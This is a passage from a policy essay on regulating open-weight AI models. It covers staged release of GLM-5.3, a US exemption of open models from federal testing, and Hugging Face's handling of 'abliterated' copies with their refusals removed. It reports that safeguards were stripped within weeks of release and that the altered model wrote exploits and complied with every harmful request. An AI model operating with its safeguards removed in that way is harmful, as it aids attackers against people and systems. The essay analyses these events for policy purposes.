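The condition for the green zone handles removability better than most company policies do, because it requires the developer to find the altered copies acceptable too. The framework also leaves loss of control of AI off its list of risks that openness makes worse, because its authors found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. Both choices reflect the multiplier reading, in which removability raises the estimate of harm and makes it less certain, but doesn't by itself determine whether to release the weights.

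In the yellow zone, nearly every available measure works by delaying publication of the weights, so it stops working once the developer publishes them. A developer should therefore move a model from yellow to green only after learning that the altered copies are less dangerous than it feared, or after society has become better prepared, and not merely because it has completed the stages.

Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, offers its own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. It first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, citing the model's potential for both good and harmful use. It then offered broader access through a hosted service, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI was more cautious than most open-weight developers have been, and the staging gave defenders some time with the model before attackers had it.

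The earlier stages did little to constrain anyone once the weights were out. Within weeks, Abliteration.ai was selling a version without refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request.

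Anthropic is a competitor, and defenders can patch known flaws, so these results don't prove that Z.AI should have withheld the weights. But they do make it reasonable to ask what Z.AI's evaluations found when its testers removed the refusals. The framework doesn't include those results, and its thresholds rest on "holistic judgment" rather than numbers an outsider could check. A company that has already announced an open release has an incentive to rate its own model green.

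### American policy in 2024 and 2026

The US government has taken two quite different approaches to open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, compare it with set thresholds, and be ready to act if the evidence changed. The NTIA focused on marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had urged a few months earlier, and treated the removability of safeguards as one factor that could raise it.

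NTIA's restraint made sense only if someone kept monitoring open-weight models. Two years later, the main federal testing programme appears to leave them out. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that called for tests of advanced models before release. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the guidelines that followed in August cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Submission is voluntary, and open-weight models made by US companies are exempt.

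*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the text, so the details are hard to check. Fortune (2026) found companies unsure whether they could voluntarily submit an open-weight model. It also noted that the framework seemed to leave out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without equal protection. These differences are real, but they support a different test for open-weight models, and the guidelines appear to contain no such test.

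Neither reading of removability justifies the exemption. On the multiplier reading, a model with state-of-the-art hacking ability needs more scrutiny before its weights become public, because fewer safeguards will remain afterwards. The independent-reason reading leads to the same conclusion more directly. The exemption makes a difference only when an American open-weight model reaches the state of the art, since weaker models wouldn't meet the criterion anyway, and that is when a test would be most useful. If officials assumed that American open-weight models were too far behind to matter, they didn't need an exemption. The exemption is easier to understand as industrial policy, intended to help American open-weight developers compete with Chinese ones.

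The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to them on the day they presented it. In mid-November, Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, still described the tests as voluntary and mentioned no change for open models.

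Congress may act instead. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both houses in November and that a Democrat is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting. Incident reports would help with hosted models, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of an incident on somebody else's machine.

The government would also need a body able to do the testing. CAISI, the centre that evaluated GLM-5.2, has been renamed CAISSI and has no permanent head. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, the kind of evidence NTIA's approach depended on. This prompted questions from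 Congress in August.

### What hosting platforms take down

Hosting platforms can act without waiting for a law. Tse and colleagues regard them as the natural place for identity checks and monitoring once a developer has published its weights. Hugging Face's content policy already prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy doesn't clearly cover models that have only had their refusals removed. Stokel-Walker found more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

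In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. It left up another altered version by the same maker, which users could download only after accepting conditions, and models that other people had advertised for attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

Moderators can apply a rule based on advertised purpose by reading a model's description, and the rule discourages people from openly marketing tools for crime. But an uploader can comply by choosing a blander name, and two copies of GLM-5.3 with the same refusals removed can do the same damage whatever their makers call them.

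Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who made the automated removal tool, argues that removing safeguards merely "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't show what anyone will use it for. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replies that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everybody goes further than that. The spread of ready-made copies supports Woodward. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic", although his company was among the first to sign the letter in favour of open weights.

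A platform could ban all models without refusals, which would assume the independent-reason reading. The ban would remove many small models that probably add nothing to what a criminal can already do, as well as copies that researchers use to study refusals. A rule based on the multiplier reading would restrict altered versions only of models that tests have shown to be dangerous without safeguards. It would cover perhaps a few dozen original models and their descendants, whatever the files were named. The platform would need the test results from developers or governments, which is another reason to publish them.

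The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI may apply to the people who make the altered copies. According to Tse and colleagues' description of the EU code of practice, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal "provider" when the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals barely affects generality or capabilities, but whether it affects systemic risk depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing.

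Platforms could also check who is uploading. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, said on a podcast that the site is necessarily permissive towards contributors, and she worries that repeated attacks on open platforms will force them to become less open. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* describes one option, letting only verified members publish models, which would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. This would affect fewer people if the platform verified only those who upload altered versions of the most capable models. Because a handful of accounts make so many of the repackaged copies, a few checks might cover a large share of them, at least until the uploaders moved to another site.
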